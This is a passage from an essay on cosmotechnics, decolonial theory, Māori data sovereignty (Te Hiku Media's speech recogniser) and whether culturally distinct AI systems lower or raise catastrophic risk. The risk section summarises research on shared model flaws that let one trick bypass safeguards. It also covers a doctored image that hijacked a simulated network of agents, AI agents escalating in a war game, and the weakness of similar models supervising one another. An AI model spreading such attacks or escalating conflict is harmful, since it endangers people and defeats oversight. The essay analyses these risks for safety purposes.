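| What would count as success? | Those people can shape, contest and reverse it | Technologies with different purposes exist |
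| What is non-European thought for? | Criticising present systems and organising political life | Developing new technologies |

A labeller in Nairobi and the founder of a Nairobi start-up share a country and perhaps a culture, but they may want opposite things from an AI company. Hui leaves each culture to develop its own cosmotechnics, but doesn't say whose version to use when its members disagree. Decolonial writers have a similar problem when they appeal to "communities", though their theory at least leads them to ask who holds power inside one.

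The last row is a difference of emphasis. *The Cloud Weaving Model for AI development* (2025) uses Indigenous knowledge to challenge the idea that humans exist to control their surroundings, and Hui wants to use Chinese thought in a similar way. Both approaches also face a problem of language. Zhu and colleagues, who apply Hui's concept to Daoist design, found it hard to explain Daoism to other designers without Western philosophical terms. This seems to fit Ngũgĩ's argument that language carries culture.

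### Hui's complaint about postcolonial theory

In 2017 Hui criticised postcolonialism for "its failure to tackle the question of technology". He develops this criticism in *On the Persistence of the Non-modern*, mainly against the Latin American philosopher Enrique Dussel. Hui groups Dussel with the postcolonial thinkers, though Dussel's followers would usually say "decolonial". Dussel hoped for a "transmodern" world in which cultures that Europe had pushed aside would talk with one another and with Europe, learning from modernity while criticising it from their own standpoints.

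Hui asks how this dialogue could work while a single technological system is transforming all its participants. He grants that Dussel paid some attention to technology, but says it never became a theme of Dussel's transmodern theory. He thanks Walter Mignolo, a leading decolonial theorist, for confirming this.

Hui illustrates his worry with a song that the Science Society of China had in the 1920s, with words by Hu Shi, a celebrated intellectual. The singers say that they don't worship nature and want to beat and boil it until it pushes their wagons and delivers their letters. Hui contrasts this with older Confucian and Daoist thought, which looked to nature for meaning. Hu Shi wrote the song without orders from any colonial governor. A decolonial reader could reply that this is exactly what Quijano meant by power over knowledge, so the two sides are closer than Hui's complaint suggests.

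Hui also objects to intellectuals who look to Indigenous ontology (Indigenous accounts of what exists) for a way out of modernity. He accepts that these accounts differ from the modern one, and retells a story from 1928 about a young woman who came down the Amazon by boat, saw a well-planted park in the city of Belém, and sighed with relief at finding nature at last. She apparently did not think of the jungle as nature. But Hui thinks modern technology has changed the world around these ways of thinking so much that they can hardly be restored. He wants to give them a future by letting them influence new technology.

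Many people who hold Indigenous views would dispute that their thought needs restoring. Hui concedes in a footnote that the anthropologist Eduardo Viveiros de Castro considers Amerindian thought "anything but obsolete". He warns more strongly against outsiders who admire Indigenous life as an escape from machines. Yılmaz similarly argues that such admiration treats non-Western people as fixed in the past, as colonial officials often did.

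Hui's charge did not fit everyone who studies colonialism, even when he made it. Mohamed and colleagues cite work on postcolonial computing from 2010, and when Hui complained in 2016 that the East had produced no original thinking about technology, he allowed postcolonial theories as an "arguable exception". A narrower version of the charge still holds, because most of what Mohamed and colleagues propose concerns who builds AI, who has a say in it and who benefits. For example, they suggest using AI to find unequal treatment in medical care, which would be a good use of existing technology but would hardly require a different kind.

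### Labour, land and extraction

Decolonial critics reply that a new philosophy of technology can leave the old owners in charge. Yılmaz argues that decolonisation has to be a struggle over labour and resources as well as ideas. The Daoist tracker that deletes its own records would still run on a phone with a lithium battery. Much of the world's lithium lies under salt flats in Bolivia, Argentina and Chile, and companies use large amounts of water and chemicals to extract it, which damages the surrounding ecosystems.

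A review in *positions politics* raises the same worry about technodiversity itself. It discusses Pollio's study of Nairobi's technology industry, which borrows Hui's term. The reviewer praises Pollio for avoiding "facile culturalism", because how people live with technology always depends partly on how companies make money in a region and on what the state does to help. On this view, an account of Nairobi's start-ups that cited a Kenyan cosmology but not their investors would omit much of what explains them.

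Hui's answer, in the introduction to a collection of his essays for Brazilian readers, is that people who see technology only as a means of extracting profit overlook its potential for decolonisation (Hui, 2021). He asks what an Amazonian, Inca or Maya cosmotechnics would be. Soviet history gives some support to his argument, since the USSR abolished private ownership of industry but still copied IBM's computers. His question also illustrates the decolonial critics' concern, however. The Inca once ruled much of the land where companies now extract lithium from salt flats, and it would be strange for an Inca cosmotechnics to ignore that extraction.

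Several authors writing in Portuguese try to combine the decolonial and cosmotechnical approaches. Aguiar and Melo da Silva treat communication technology as an instrument of coloniality, then use cosmotechnics to rethink its role. They also survey projects that use AI for decolonial ends. Almeida, in *Descolonizar a tecnologia digital*, begins with the resources AI consumes and the damage it does to the environment, then turns to Hui for other ways of imagining technology. Sousa (2024), in *Pensando além das "Ruínas" do Antropoceno*, connects the work of Hui and two other philosophers to Latin American debates about extraction. Each approach can make up for the other's weaknesses, but they may still lead to different conclusions about a particular system.

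### Labelling the eldest child's dilemma

Suppose the 100 annotators, who split 70 to 30 over whether the eldest child should go or stay, work in Nairobi for an American company. The company trains its chatbot on their choices between two replies.

A decolonial critic would first ask why the labelling is done in Nairobi. Mohamed and colleagues write that companies often send such work to places with low pay and limited labour laws, many of them former colonies, and that in extreme cases prisoners do it. Murray-Rust and colleagues mention Kenyans who rate replies for a dollar an hour. Mohamed and colleagues note that the work also brings income and flexible hours, so they don't treat it as simple exploitation. But annotators usually have no share in the finished product and don't help decide what it is for.

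Better pay would not change what the chatbot learns if the annotators split the same way, and training could still make the reply the minority preferred very rare. A decolonial critic could well object to the annotators' instructions too, which determine whose knowledge counts. But the theory doesn't include an alternative to choosing between two replies.

Cosmotechnics is more useful here. Hui holds that people find moral order in the world through their relations with it. This gives a reason to doubt that an annotator's click can capture what the child owes the parents, because the annotator has never met the family and will not learn what happened to it. A designer who took this seriously might stop collecting clicks and judge replies by how the family fared later, as a role-based developer would.

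The same designer could still underpay people. A company in Seoul could write thoroughly Confucian instructions, pay workers in Nairobi a dollar an hour to follow them, and meet Hui's definition of cosmotechnics just as well as if it paid more. Hui has remarked on the low pay of such workers, but his definition doesn't address it, and neither does the story of Pao Ding. The definition also includes many moral orders that have permitted worse, which weakens the reply that no moral order worth the name would permit this.

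Both criticisms apply to the annotators' instructions. If the workers in Nairobi could help write those instructions, and could reject both replies because neither asked what the parents wanted, they would have some power over the system, and the company would have to consider a different idea of a good answer. They would still need decent pay, and the company could still overrule them, which is why some Indigenous projects insist on owning the data and the model.

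## Indigenous data sovereignty and community-built AI

Many Indigenous AI projects begin with data because a community gains little from owning a model if outsiders control the recordings and texts used to train it. The best-documented example is a Māori radio station in New Zealand that built its own speech recogniser and decides who may use it.

### Rights over data

*The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (Carroll, Garba and colleagues, 2020) defines Indigenous data sovereignty as Indigenous peoples' assertion of rights and interests in data about themselves, their territories and their ways of life. This data includes census and health records, oral histories, clan knowledge and a people's knowledge of its land and animals. Non-Indigenous governments and institutions hold most of it.

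Indigenous researchers and their allies drafted the CARE principles at a workshop in Botswana in 2018:

- Collective benefit: the people can use the data and gain from it.
- Authority to control: they set the rules for it, and help govern data that others hold.
- Responsibility: anyone who works with the data builds respectful relationships with them and helps them develop their own skills.
- Ethics: they judge the harms, benefits and possible future uses by their own values.

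The CARE principles are meant to complement FAIR, a standard for making scientific data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. Suppose a university holds recordings of an elder telling her tribe's history. It could satisfy FAIR with a catalogue entry, a common file format and clear terms of use. Under CARE, it would also have to ask whether the tribe set those terms, and whether the tribe would want a company to train a voice model on the elder's speech. The university could satisfy both, because FAIR doesn't require the recordings to be open to everyone.

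The Open Data Charter's principle that government data should be "open by default" is harder to reconcile with CARE. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* objects that rules for sharing data ignore history and differences in power. If a tribe and Google had free access to the same recordings, Google could do far more with them. But a tribe that shares nothing may miss out on tools that would help its language survive. *It's how you do things that matters* (2024) finds that this tension underlies CARE and two similar sets of principles from Australia and New Zealand.

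Privacy law doesn't settle the matter because it mostly protects individuals. *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data* (Kukutai, 2024) gives the example of *whakapapa*, or genealogy, including ancestry and DNA, which many Māori consider sacred. A person who consents to a DNA test also reveals information about relatives who did not consent. Similarly, the eldest child in Seoul reveals information about the parents by describing their finances to a chatbot. New Zealand's Privacy Act does not recognise collective privacy, and the country has no law on Māori data sovereignty.

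Data sovereignty can also mean getting access to data. The 2018 census missed nearly a third of Māori. Kukutai describes how tribes later used government vaccination figures to decide which neighbourhoods to visit during the COVID-19 pandemic.

### How Te Hiku Media taught a computer Māori

Te Hiku Media has broadcast from the small town of Kaitaia since 1990 and belongs to five *iwi*, or tribes, of New Zealand's Far North. Its main purpose is to revive *te reo*, the Māori language. From 1867 the law required Māori children to be taught only in English, and schools beat some of them for speaking te reo. According to the Pulitzer Center's *A New Vision of Artificial Intelligence for the People* (2022), the share of Māori who spoke te reo later fell from 90% to 12% within a generation.

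The station had an archive of recordings of older speakers, including the grandmother of its chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones. He and the technology chief, Keoni Mahelona, who is Native Hawaiian, wanted to put it online but disliked the rights that Facebook and YouTube would acquire over anything uploaded, so Te Hiku built its own platform. Jones also wanted learners to see a transcript beside each interview, but few people knew the language well enough to write one. A speech recogniser would need many hours of transcribed audio to learn from.

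Many learners who couldn't transcribe an elder's speech could still read a sentence aloud, so the team wrote sentences covering all the sounds of the language and asked people to record them. In 2018 it invited Māori groups, including dance troupes and canoe-racing teams, to compete for a $5,000 prize. In ten days about 2,500 people made some 200,000 recordings, totalling 310 hours. One teacher recorded 4,000 phrases. Te Hiku had promised to act as guardian of the recordings, and a data scientist on the project, quoted by the Pulitzer Center, thinks only a Māori organisation could have collected them.

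The software was much more conventional. Te Hiku first adapted DeepSpeech, Mozilla's open-source speech recogniser, and reached 86% accuracy. It later moved to Nvidia's version of Conformer, a network that combines the attention mechanism of language models with filters suited to short stretches of sound. It trains its models in Kaitaia on a machine it bought at half price.

*Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) reports that the training data for Te Hiku's speech recogniser grew from about 400 to 5,000 hours, while its word error rate fell from 27% to 10%. In 2026 the figures usually cited are still 92% accuracy for te reo and 82% for speech that mixes it with English. Scoop (2024) calls this the best in the world. But Te Hiku measures error rates on sentences its own staff selected, so the rates don't show how other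 companies' recognisers would perform on the same speech.

### A better score that Te Hiku rejected

The word error rate is

WER = (S + D + I) / N

where S is the number of words the recogniser gets wrong, D the number it leaves out, I the number it adds, and N the number of words in the correct transcript. Every error counts the same.

Leoni and colleagues at Te Hiku describe a version that improved this score but that they refused to release. The old version often lost text when a second person began speaking, so the engineers trained the model on joined clips of different speakers. The new version handled changes of speaker better but could no longer transcribe the local dialect.

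In the Far North, many native speakers pronounce "wh" as "h", so *whakarongo* (listen) sounds like "hakarongo". People still spell it with "wh", as earlier versions did, but the new version sometimes turned *whakamua* (forward) into *haka mua*, a meaningless phrase that translates roughly as "dance front". It also confused *ko* and *kua*, two words that can begin a sentence.

The formula counts *haka mua* as two errors, one wrong word and one added word. Suppose the new version recovered 30 words the old one had lost, but broke ten dialect words in this way. It would make ten fewer errors overall, and an engineer who looked only at the score would release it.

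At Te Hiku, two or three language specialists read the model's transcripts and then meet the engineers. They would have accepted the *ko* and *kua* mistakes temporarily, because the sentences were still grammatical, but not the dialect mistakes, because the model was supposed to represent the five tribes. The team suspected that the dialect mistakes came from 930 hours of added English audio, in which an "h" sound nearly always goes with the letter h. Adding about 90 hours of regional Māori speech and more than 500 hours of artificially mixed Māori and English solved the problem, and the error rate fell further.

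The score therefore differed from the specialists' judgment only temporarily. An ordinary company could also have caught the mistake by testing each dialect separately, but it would first have had to decide that a dialect spoken by a few thousand people justified delaying a release. Te Hiku had more reason to delay because its owners speak that dialect.

### Guardianship instead of ownership

Te Hiku controls access to its tools through licences based on *kaitiakitanga*, usually translated as guardianship. Te Hiku Media's *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* (2022) explains that the station looks after the recordings under *tikanga*, or Māori custom, but does not own them. *Tikanga* includes respecting the people the recordings came from, and any benefit must go back to the source.

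Several versions of the licence exist:

| Tool | What the licence requires |
|---|---|
| Papa Reo, which lets other programs use the speech recogniser | Users sign a binding agreement not to use it for surveillance, tracking, mining Māori data or building collections of Māori text or speech |
| Kaituhi, which transcribes audio | Nobody may use it to build Māori data sets or language models, and whoever uploads a recording remains its guardian |
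| Rongo, a pronunciation app | Recordings stay on the phone unless the user shares them, and Te Hiku may use shared ones for te reo and Māori-led research |

Without the Kaituhi rule, a company could use the tool to transcribe thousands of hours of Māori radio and then train its own speech recogniser on the transcripts, which would be a form of distillation.

Te Hiku Media refuses to release its data openly, which surprises many programmers, especially since it started with Mozilla's open-source model. Its *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License* explains that most Indigenous people lack the resources to benefit from public tools, so open access would mainly help others. The station has also dismissed data scientists who, in Jones's words, "just want access to our data". When companies such as Duolingo sought recordings from Māori speakers to build language courses, Mahelona compared it to "taking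 our land and selling it back to us". *Power to the People (2022)* summarises the argument as one about control over the language's future, which commercial tools would otherwise help to shape.

The argument is persuasive for recordings of elders, which nobody can replace. It is less persuasive for the tools made from them, because even a Māori programmer who wants to try an idea has to ask permission. Te Hiku does share its data with related peoples. A researcher used it as the base for a Cook Islands model that reached about 70% accuracy with only tens of hours of local speech.

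According to the Pulitzer Center, no other organisation had used the licence as of 2022, and it was unclear whether anyone could enforce it. Others have since adopted it. *The Development of a Labelled te reo Māori-English Bilingual Database* (2022) places its data under the licence, and Digital.govt.nz's *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab* makes it the default for cultural content from a government lab. Enforcement is still the licence's main weakness, because a contract binds only the people who sign it.

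### Other projects

Te Taka Keegan, a computer scientist at the University of Waikato, has built a synthetic voice in the Waikato-Maniapoto dialect. *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026) reports that he has not released it to the public. The model reproduces the voice of a woman named Katipa, and Keegan is discussing its future with her three tribes because he thinks they should be its guardians instead of the university. A Wellington company has donated hosting and computing power for one year.

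Te Hiku's success also encouraged Michael and Caroline Running Wolf to work on speech recognition for Makah, a language of the Pacific Northwest with about a dozen speakers left. Michael Running Wolf now leads First Languages AI Reality (FLAIR), a project at the Montreal institute Mila that develops speech recognisers for Indigenous languages in North America. Tools that worked for Māori may not be enough for Makah, in which a single word can say what takes a whole sentence in English. Speakers will therefore keep using words that were not in a recogniser's training data, and one wrong ending makes the whole word count as an error.

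Masakhane, whose name means "we build together" in isiZulu, is a network of African researchers and volunteers founded in 2019. It lets people without formal training contribute as translators, annotators and evaluators. Its 2020 paper *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* presented translation models for more than 30 African languages, with human evaluation for about a third of them, and made the data and code public. Many of these languages have millions of speakers, so a company's model is less likely to become the main authority on how to speak them.

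The *Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Position Paper* (2020) goes further than any of these systems by asking designers to recognise that all computing is cultural and to consider everything a computer depends on, including minerals. It grew out of workshops in Hawaiʻi led by the artist and technologist Jason Edward Lewis and others. In one chapter, the Lakota artist Suzanne Kite uses the steps for building a sweat lodge as a guide to building a computer. She begins with the stones, which in Lakota thought are beings with whom people have relationships. A designer who followed her approach would have to justify using materials such as lithium before choosing a chip.

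Lewis also helps lead Abundant Intelligences, a research programme that began in 2023 and tries to base AI on Indigenous knowledge from the start. It has roughly C$23 million in funding, mostly from Canadian public sources, which is a lot for this field but very little for training a leading model.

### Whether this is technodiversity

The working systems differ from commercial ones mainly in who runs them and what they are for:

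| Level | Te Hiku's recogniser | Masakhane's translation models |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Māori text, including from northern dialects | Translations for African languages |
| Data and weights | Community recordings and archives, under guardianship | Texts that participants helped collect, open to all |
| Objective and evaluation | Standard training, but language specialists can block a release | Standard training and scores, with speakers judging some translations |
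| Architecture and hardware | Mozilla's design, then Nvidia's | Standard neural networks |
| Purposes and institutions | Five tribes want to revive their language | African researchers want to build tools for their own languages |

Te Hiku has a good claim to meet all three conditions for a second cosmotechnics suggested by the example of Chinese medicine. It has its own description of a recording, as a *taonga* (treasure) connected to the speaker's ancestors and descendants. It also has its own idea of a good result, which is why it rejected the better score. For the larger order, *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* draws on the anthropologist Merata Kawharu's description of guardianship as a set of relationships between gods, ancestors and living guardians. These beliefs affect who labels the data, who may use the model and when it is ready, so they also fit Hui's phrase "through technical activities".

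However, the network still represents speech as numbers, and training rewards it for predicting the right text. A sceptic could say that Te Hiku is a well-governed organisation using ordinary technology, and that guardianship is the Māori name for good data management. Saving a language isn't a distinctively Māori aim either, since speakers of Irish and Romansh share it.

But Hui can hardly require a new kind of network, because the knife in his example of Pao Ding was ordinary too. He asked whether Indigenous people in the Amazon could have an alternative to the services everyone else uses. Te Hiku has built an alternative of this sort in Whare Kōrero, an app that carries all the country's tribal radio stations while each keeps control of its own material. Te Hiku is therefore a stronger case than Hui's own examples from computing, one of which was a planned prototype and another a complaint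 about family trees. It also counts against his suggestion that modern technology has left Indigenous ways of thinking in need of restoration, because the people in Kaitaia were already using theirs to decide when to release software.

### Limits and replies

Few communities could copy Te Hiku. Māori make up about 17% of New Zealand's population, and te reo's alphabet and sounds are similar enough to English for English-centred tools to work. Lewis told the Pulitzer Center that most communities are too small for such "happy accidents". A speech recogniser also needs far less data than a chatbot that could advise a family in te reo. In a talk that MIT News covered in March 2026, the journalist Karen Hao argued that people can get the benefits of AI without today's enormous models. That is true of transcription, but much less clear for a general assistant.

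Money is a more immediate problem. According to a release carried by RNZ, New Zealand's public broadcaster, the government is funding Papa Reo for seven years from 2020, so the grant should end around 2027. The state once suppressed the language and now pays for much of the work to revive it, but a future government could stop the funding. Te Hiku also depends on Nvidia for its software toolkit, as Lee notes in *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language* on Nvidia's own blog. Like the Swiss with Apertus, Te Hiku could keep running its current model if Nvidia cut it off.

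Large companies can avoid the licence by collecting Māori audio from the web. OpenAI's 2022 paper on its speech recogniser Whisper lists 1,381 hours of Māori among its web audio, more than four times what Te Hiku gathered in its competition. The true figure may be lower, because OpenAI found that much of the audio labelled as Welsh was actually English. Te Hiku's staff condemned Whisper as another case of colonisation. Jones argues in Scoop that such companies make worse tools because they don't involve proficient speakers. Te Hiku's advantage in quality could disappear as the companies' models improve, but the objection about consent would remain.

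Te Hiku may eventually need these companies anyway, because most people will use te reo on a phone only if Apple or Google supports it. Jones expects this and intended the licence partly to set terms for such partnerships. *Google Maps Learns to Speak Te Reo Māori with Greater Accuracy* (Tukaki, 2026) reports that Te Taura Whiri i te Reo Māori, the Māori Language Commission, has already worked with Google to improve the pronunciation of place names. Drivers across New Zealand, including many who would never install a Māori app, will hear the improved pronunciation.

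Māori organisations are also trying to influence government and companies. In October 2025, Te Kāhui Raraunga, which works on data for tribal leaders, urged government agencies to adopt its framework for protecting Māori data in AI. Kirikowhai Mikaere, one of its leaders, said data sovereignty is "not about restriction" and could help New Zealand stand out in a global market (RNZ, *Iwi leaders unveil AI safeguards to protect Māori data*, 2025). Tukaki announced a partnership to make tikanga central to AI in *Māori-Led AI* (August 2026).

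It is still unsettled who may decide for a people. The commission speaks for the language nationally, Te Hiku answers to five tribes, and for many purposes the main social unit is the *hapū*, a smaller kinship group within a tribe. *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* reports that 84% of the five tribes' members live outside the Far North. A member in Auckland might gladly give Google the recordings in exchange for a phone that understands her children, while an elder in Kaitaia might refuse whatever Google offered. The article acknowledges that withholding knowledge to protect it can keep it from the people it belongs to. Kukutai describes digital labels that communities can attach to biological data, including one for cases where several communities have rights. A researcher who sees that label knows to ask more than one group, but not what to do if they disagree.

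## Whether culturally distinct AI systems lower or raise catastrophic risk

If Te Hiku's speech recogniser fails, some transcripts are wrong, but AI safety researchers worry about much more capable systems whose failure could kill a great many people, for example by helping someone make a pandemic virus or by escalating a war. Many culturally distinct systems could be safer or more dangerous than one, depending mostly on whether a single failure is enough to cause a catastrophe and whether the systems fail for different reasons.

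### Ten systems and a shared flaw

Suppose ten countries each run their own AI system, and each system has a 1% chance of failing badly in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one system fails is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. The chance that all ten fail is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰.

Now suppose that half of each system's risk comes from a flaw they all share, such as safeguards that the same trick can bypass. Each system still has a 1% chance of failing, but there is now a 0.5% chance that they all fail together.

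| Ten systems, each with a 1% risk | At least one fails | All ten fail |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 9.6% | 1 in 10²⁰ |
| Half the risk comes from a shared flaw | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| Ten copies of one system | 1% | 1% |

If one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe, as with a virus that spreads from one country to the rest, ten copies of a single system are safest and ten independent systems are the most dangerous. If a catastrophe requires all ten to fail, the order reverses. The table also assumes that ten separate teams would build equally reliable systems. If smaller testing budgets raised each independent system's risk of failure to 3%, the chance of at least one failure would be 26%.

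Many disasters fall between these extremes, because one system has to fail and another has to miss the failure. If the two systems are independent, the chance that both happen is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. With the shared flaw, it is about 1 in 200, so the second system only halves the risk, and adding eight more would hardly reduce it further.

### What plurality could protect

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) defines algorithmic monoculture as many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. The usual worry about monoculture comes from farming, where one disease can ruin every field if all farmers plant the same crop. The paper shows that algorithmic monoculture can do harm even without such a shock. Suppose two firms hire from the same pool of applicants. If they share a ranking, the firm that hires second gets the applicant ranked second.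 If each has its own, that firm gets a fresh judgement of the remaining applicants, which can be worth more than the shared ranking's greater accuracy. Yet each firm gains by adopting the shared ranking whatever the other does, so both adopt it and can end up worse off.

Governments choosing a base model could be in a similar position. Each might sensibly pick the best one available, although together they would learn more from a mix of different, somewhat weaker models, but only if the best model's lead is small enough.

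Raghavan has since argued that critics exaggerate the harm. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, accept that several equally accurate algorithms provide better information than just one. But they think monoculture may make flaws easier to find and fix, because every outcome depends on the same algorithm. They write mainly about hiring, where a flaw can show up in many small mistakes before anyone corrects it, but there would be no such warning of a flaw that first shows up in a catastrophe.

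Culturally distinct AI systems could also keep one set of values from becoming permanent. If every chatbot spent fifty years telling eldest children to leave home, later generations might have no example of a society in which they stayed. Rios-Sialer (2026) argues in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* that this kind of loss should be a central concern of AI safety. If models offer too little variety, people may become less able to imagine alternatives and gradually lose influence over their own culture.

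The evidence that homogenisation raises catastrophic risk is still thin. In Rios-Sialer's experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote love stories about a nurse and by default made the nurse a woman in a relationship with a man, which is a stereotype but far from a catastrophe. Rios-Sialer also cites social networks, where recommendations have fed polarisation and even genocide. But polarisation drives groups apart, so it is an odd example of homogenisation. Some uniformity is also desirable, such as every system refusing to explain how to make a virus more contagious.

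### Whether different makers' models fail together

Models from different companies often give similar replies to open-ended requests, but this doesn't show that they make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured mistakes directly by comparing 71 models on exam questions with three wrong options each. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. Among 349 models on a separate leaderboard, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had made them.

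Comparing models' shared errors with random choice can overstate how correlated they are, because some wrong answers are more tempting and would attract independent test-takers too. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) adjusts for this by checking how often other models agreed on a wrong answer to the same question. Across 38 models and ten benchmarks, pairs still failed together more often than expected. This may be partly because some questions are hard for every model, but the shared failures still matter to anyone who relies on one model to catch another's mistakes.

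They then looked for a kind of difference between models that predicts separate failures. They first compared the meaning of the models' answers to open-ended prompts. Shared failure, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, was almost the same for the pairs whose answers were closest in meaning (0.141) and those furthest apart (0.139). They also compressed two models' answers together, as in a zip file. If the combined file is hardly larger than one model's file alone, the answers share many written patterns. By this measure, after a correction for which characters the models used, shared failure fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the least similar.

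This weakens the hope that cultural tuning will make AI safer as a side effect. A Korean model and an American one could give an eldest child opposite advice and still be vulnerable to the same trick. However, Tieman and Markou did not test this directly. They removed answers with more than a few Chinese characters, and the models' answers did not differ much in meaning to begin with.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an even stronger correlation. On 568 forecasting questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters in earlier research. But the paper defines error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Two people who independently forecast close to 50% every time would also have highly correlated errors, because both would be too low whenever the event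 happened and too high whenever it didn't. A fair comparison would need human forecasts on the same questions, scored the same way.

Programming tests give a better idea of how much protection a second model provides. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. Their programs often failed on the same inputs, and majority voting improved results less than half as much as it would have if the failures had been independent. No combination beat the best single model, but programs from different models failed together less often than programs from the same model. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a more encouraging experiment, in which voting among three versions cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131.

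*Builder, Defender, Breaker* also points out that any number of models can check a program against its specification without detecting that the specification is wrong. Similarly, if every developer of a national chatbot rewards replies that users like, ten chatbots could all encourage the same harmful dependence, and none would count it as an error.

### Localized models on a shared base

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, offer a way to measure whether systems with common parts fail together:

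H = (share of people whom every system fails) / (product of the systems' failure rates)

If H is 1, the systems fail the same people no more often than they would by chance. In the ten-country example, which counts years instead of people, the shared flaw makes H about 5 × 10¹⁷.

In their tests, systems that shared training data were consistently more likely to fail the same people. Sharing a base model had mixed effects, depending on how developers adapted it. Outcomes were more uniform when developers trained only a small layer on top of an unchanged base than when they fine-tuned the base itself. The models tested were much smaller than today's, but if the pattern holds, a national chatbot that consists of Llama and a system prompt will probably keep more of Llama's flaws than one whose developers continued Llama's pretraining for months.

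Kim and colleagues' figures suggest that a common base modestly increases shared errors. Other things being equal, models with the same base architecture agreed on wrong answers about 8 percentage points more often, on a leaderboard where the average was 42%. So a Thai model built on Llama probably shares more failures with Llama than Apertus does, but Apertus is unlikely to be fully independent of either, because all three were trained on much of the same web data and share chip suppliers.

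An attack that exploits a flaw in a shared base model can spread quickly. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which a single doctored image could take over a simulated network of up to a million AI agents, because each compromised agent passed the attack on during ordinary conversation. If the agents had used several unrelated models, the attacker would probably have needed an image that worked on every model.

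Researchers could test localized models directly by trying the same attacks on SEA-LION, Gemma, Apertus and a Korean model in several languages, then calculating H. The test might also reveal an advantage of local development, since a team in Cambodia is more likely than one in California to notice that a model's safeguards work in English but fail in Khmer.

### More actors and more conflict

In 2016 Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the "unilateralist's curse", which arises when several well-meaning actors can each take a step alone and each relies on its own judgement of whether the step is wise. Suppose releasing a certain model's weights would be a disaster, and each developer able to release them has an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding it is safe. The chance of release is 10% with one developer, 41% with five and 65% with ten, because one developer's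 mistake is enough.

Independent judgement makes this problem worse, so Bostrom and his co-authors recommend that actors defer more to the group, for example by holding a vote. This is reasonable among scientists who trust one another, but much harder among governments that suspect one another of wanting a head start.

Most localized models add little to this danger today. Apertus and SEA-LION are far behind the best American and Chinese models, so their developers have few ways to cause a catastrophe by mistake. The danger depends on how many organisations have a model that could cause a disaster on its own. That number will grow if governments decide that sovereignty requires a leading model, or if developers release such models for anyone to adapt.

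Competition between governments could also lead each to test less to keep up. Hui's distinction between new products and new purposes matters here because countries race when they measure progress in the same way. A national laboratory that aims for the top of the usual benchmarks adds another competitor, but a tribal radio station that wants accurate transcripts of its own dialect does not. Diversity of purpose might therefore reduce racing where ordinary localization would increase it. But a country that leaves the race is still exposed to those that stay in it, as China was to British gunboats.

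AI systems with the same goal can produce a bad result together even when each follows its local rules correctly. Hammond and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which cars move right to let an ambulance pass, and another on Indian rules, under which they move left. When paired, the two copies blocked the ambulance in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for two untuned copies. The experiment used an old model, and the cars would probably have avoided most of the failures if they had been given a chance to agree on a side.

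Giving each system good values would not solve this. Hammond and colleagues use "alignment" to mean a system's faithfulness to the person or organisation it serves, and argue that perfectly aligned systems can still come into conflict if the people they serve want different things. In the eldest child's case, the parents' chatbot and the extended family's could both do their jobs well and still make the quarrel worse.

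Yet uniform systems don't guarantee peace either. Hammond and colleagues cite a simulation in which AI agents ran eight countries. All five ordinary models tested showed some form of escalation, though no one had given them different national values. Similar models may also be better at predicting one another, which helps when they should cooperate but is dangerous when one is supposed to supervise the other.

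### One authority or a patchwork

In a 2006 essay, Bostrom defined a "singleton" as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, strong enough to prevent threats to its own position. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. A singleton could stop arms races and keep a reckless laboratory from acting alone. But if it went bad, all of civilisation would go bad with it, and nobody outside would be left to correct it. For the ten countries, a singleton lowers the risk from any one actor but raises the risk from a shared flaw.

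A singleton, such as a world authority, need not impose one way of life. It could forbid the release of models that design viruses and still let families in Seoul decide for themselves how to care for their parents. But an institution strong enough to enforce that ban could later decide to impose its views on family care as well.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress*, favor spreading authority widely. They reject the assumption that people would agree on one ethics if they were rational and informed enough. They compare society to a patchwork quilt that courts, customs and negotiation hold together. In their view, communities should shape the AI systems they use, and several overlapping authorities should govern those systems, so that no part of society can dominate the rest. They also think imposing one set of values on everyone would provoke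 resistance and make careful cooperation on AI harder.

This is a good answer to the fear of concentrated power, which Leibo and colleagues consider the fundamental risk, but a weaker answer to disasters that one community can cause without dominating anyone. They acknowledge that countries may never begin joint action against extinction because they disagree about what to protect and who should pay, and that those that do begin may be tempted to let others bear the cost. They suggest better institutions for these problems but don't say which ones would be strong enough.

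They also allow many local systems to be built on one base model, whose provider would maintain the basic safety limits. Communities could then choose their own approach to family advice while sharing the same limits on help with viruses, which seems the right division. But the systems would again share a flaw, since one way around the provider's limits could work on all of them. Two or three unrelated base models with the same few prohibitions would be safer, provided that no additional model came from a careless developer.

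### Shared rules between rivals

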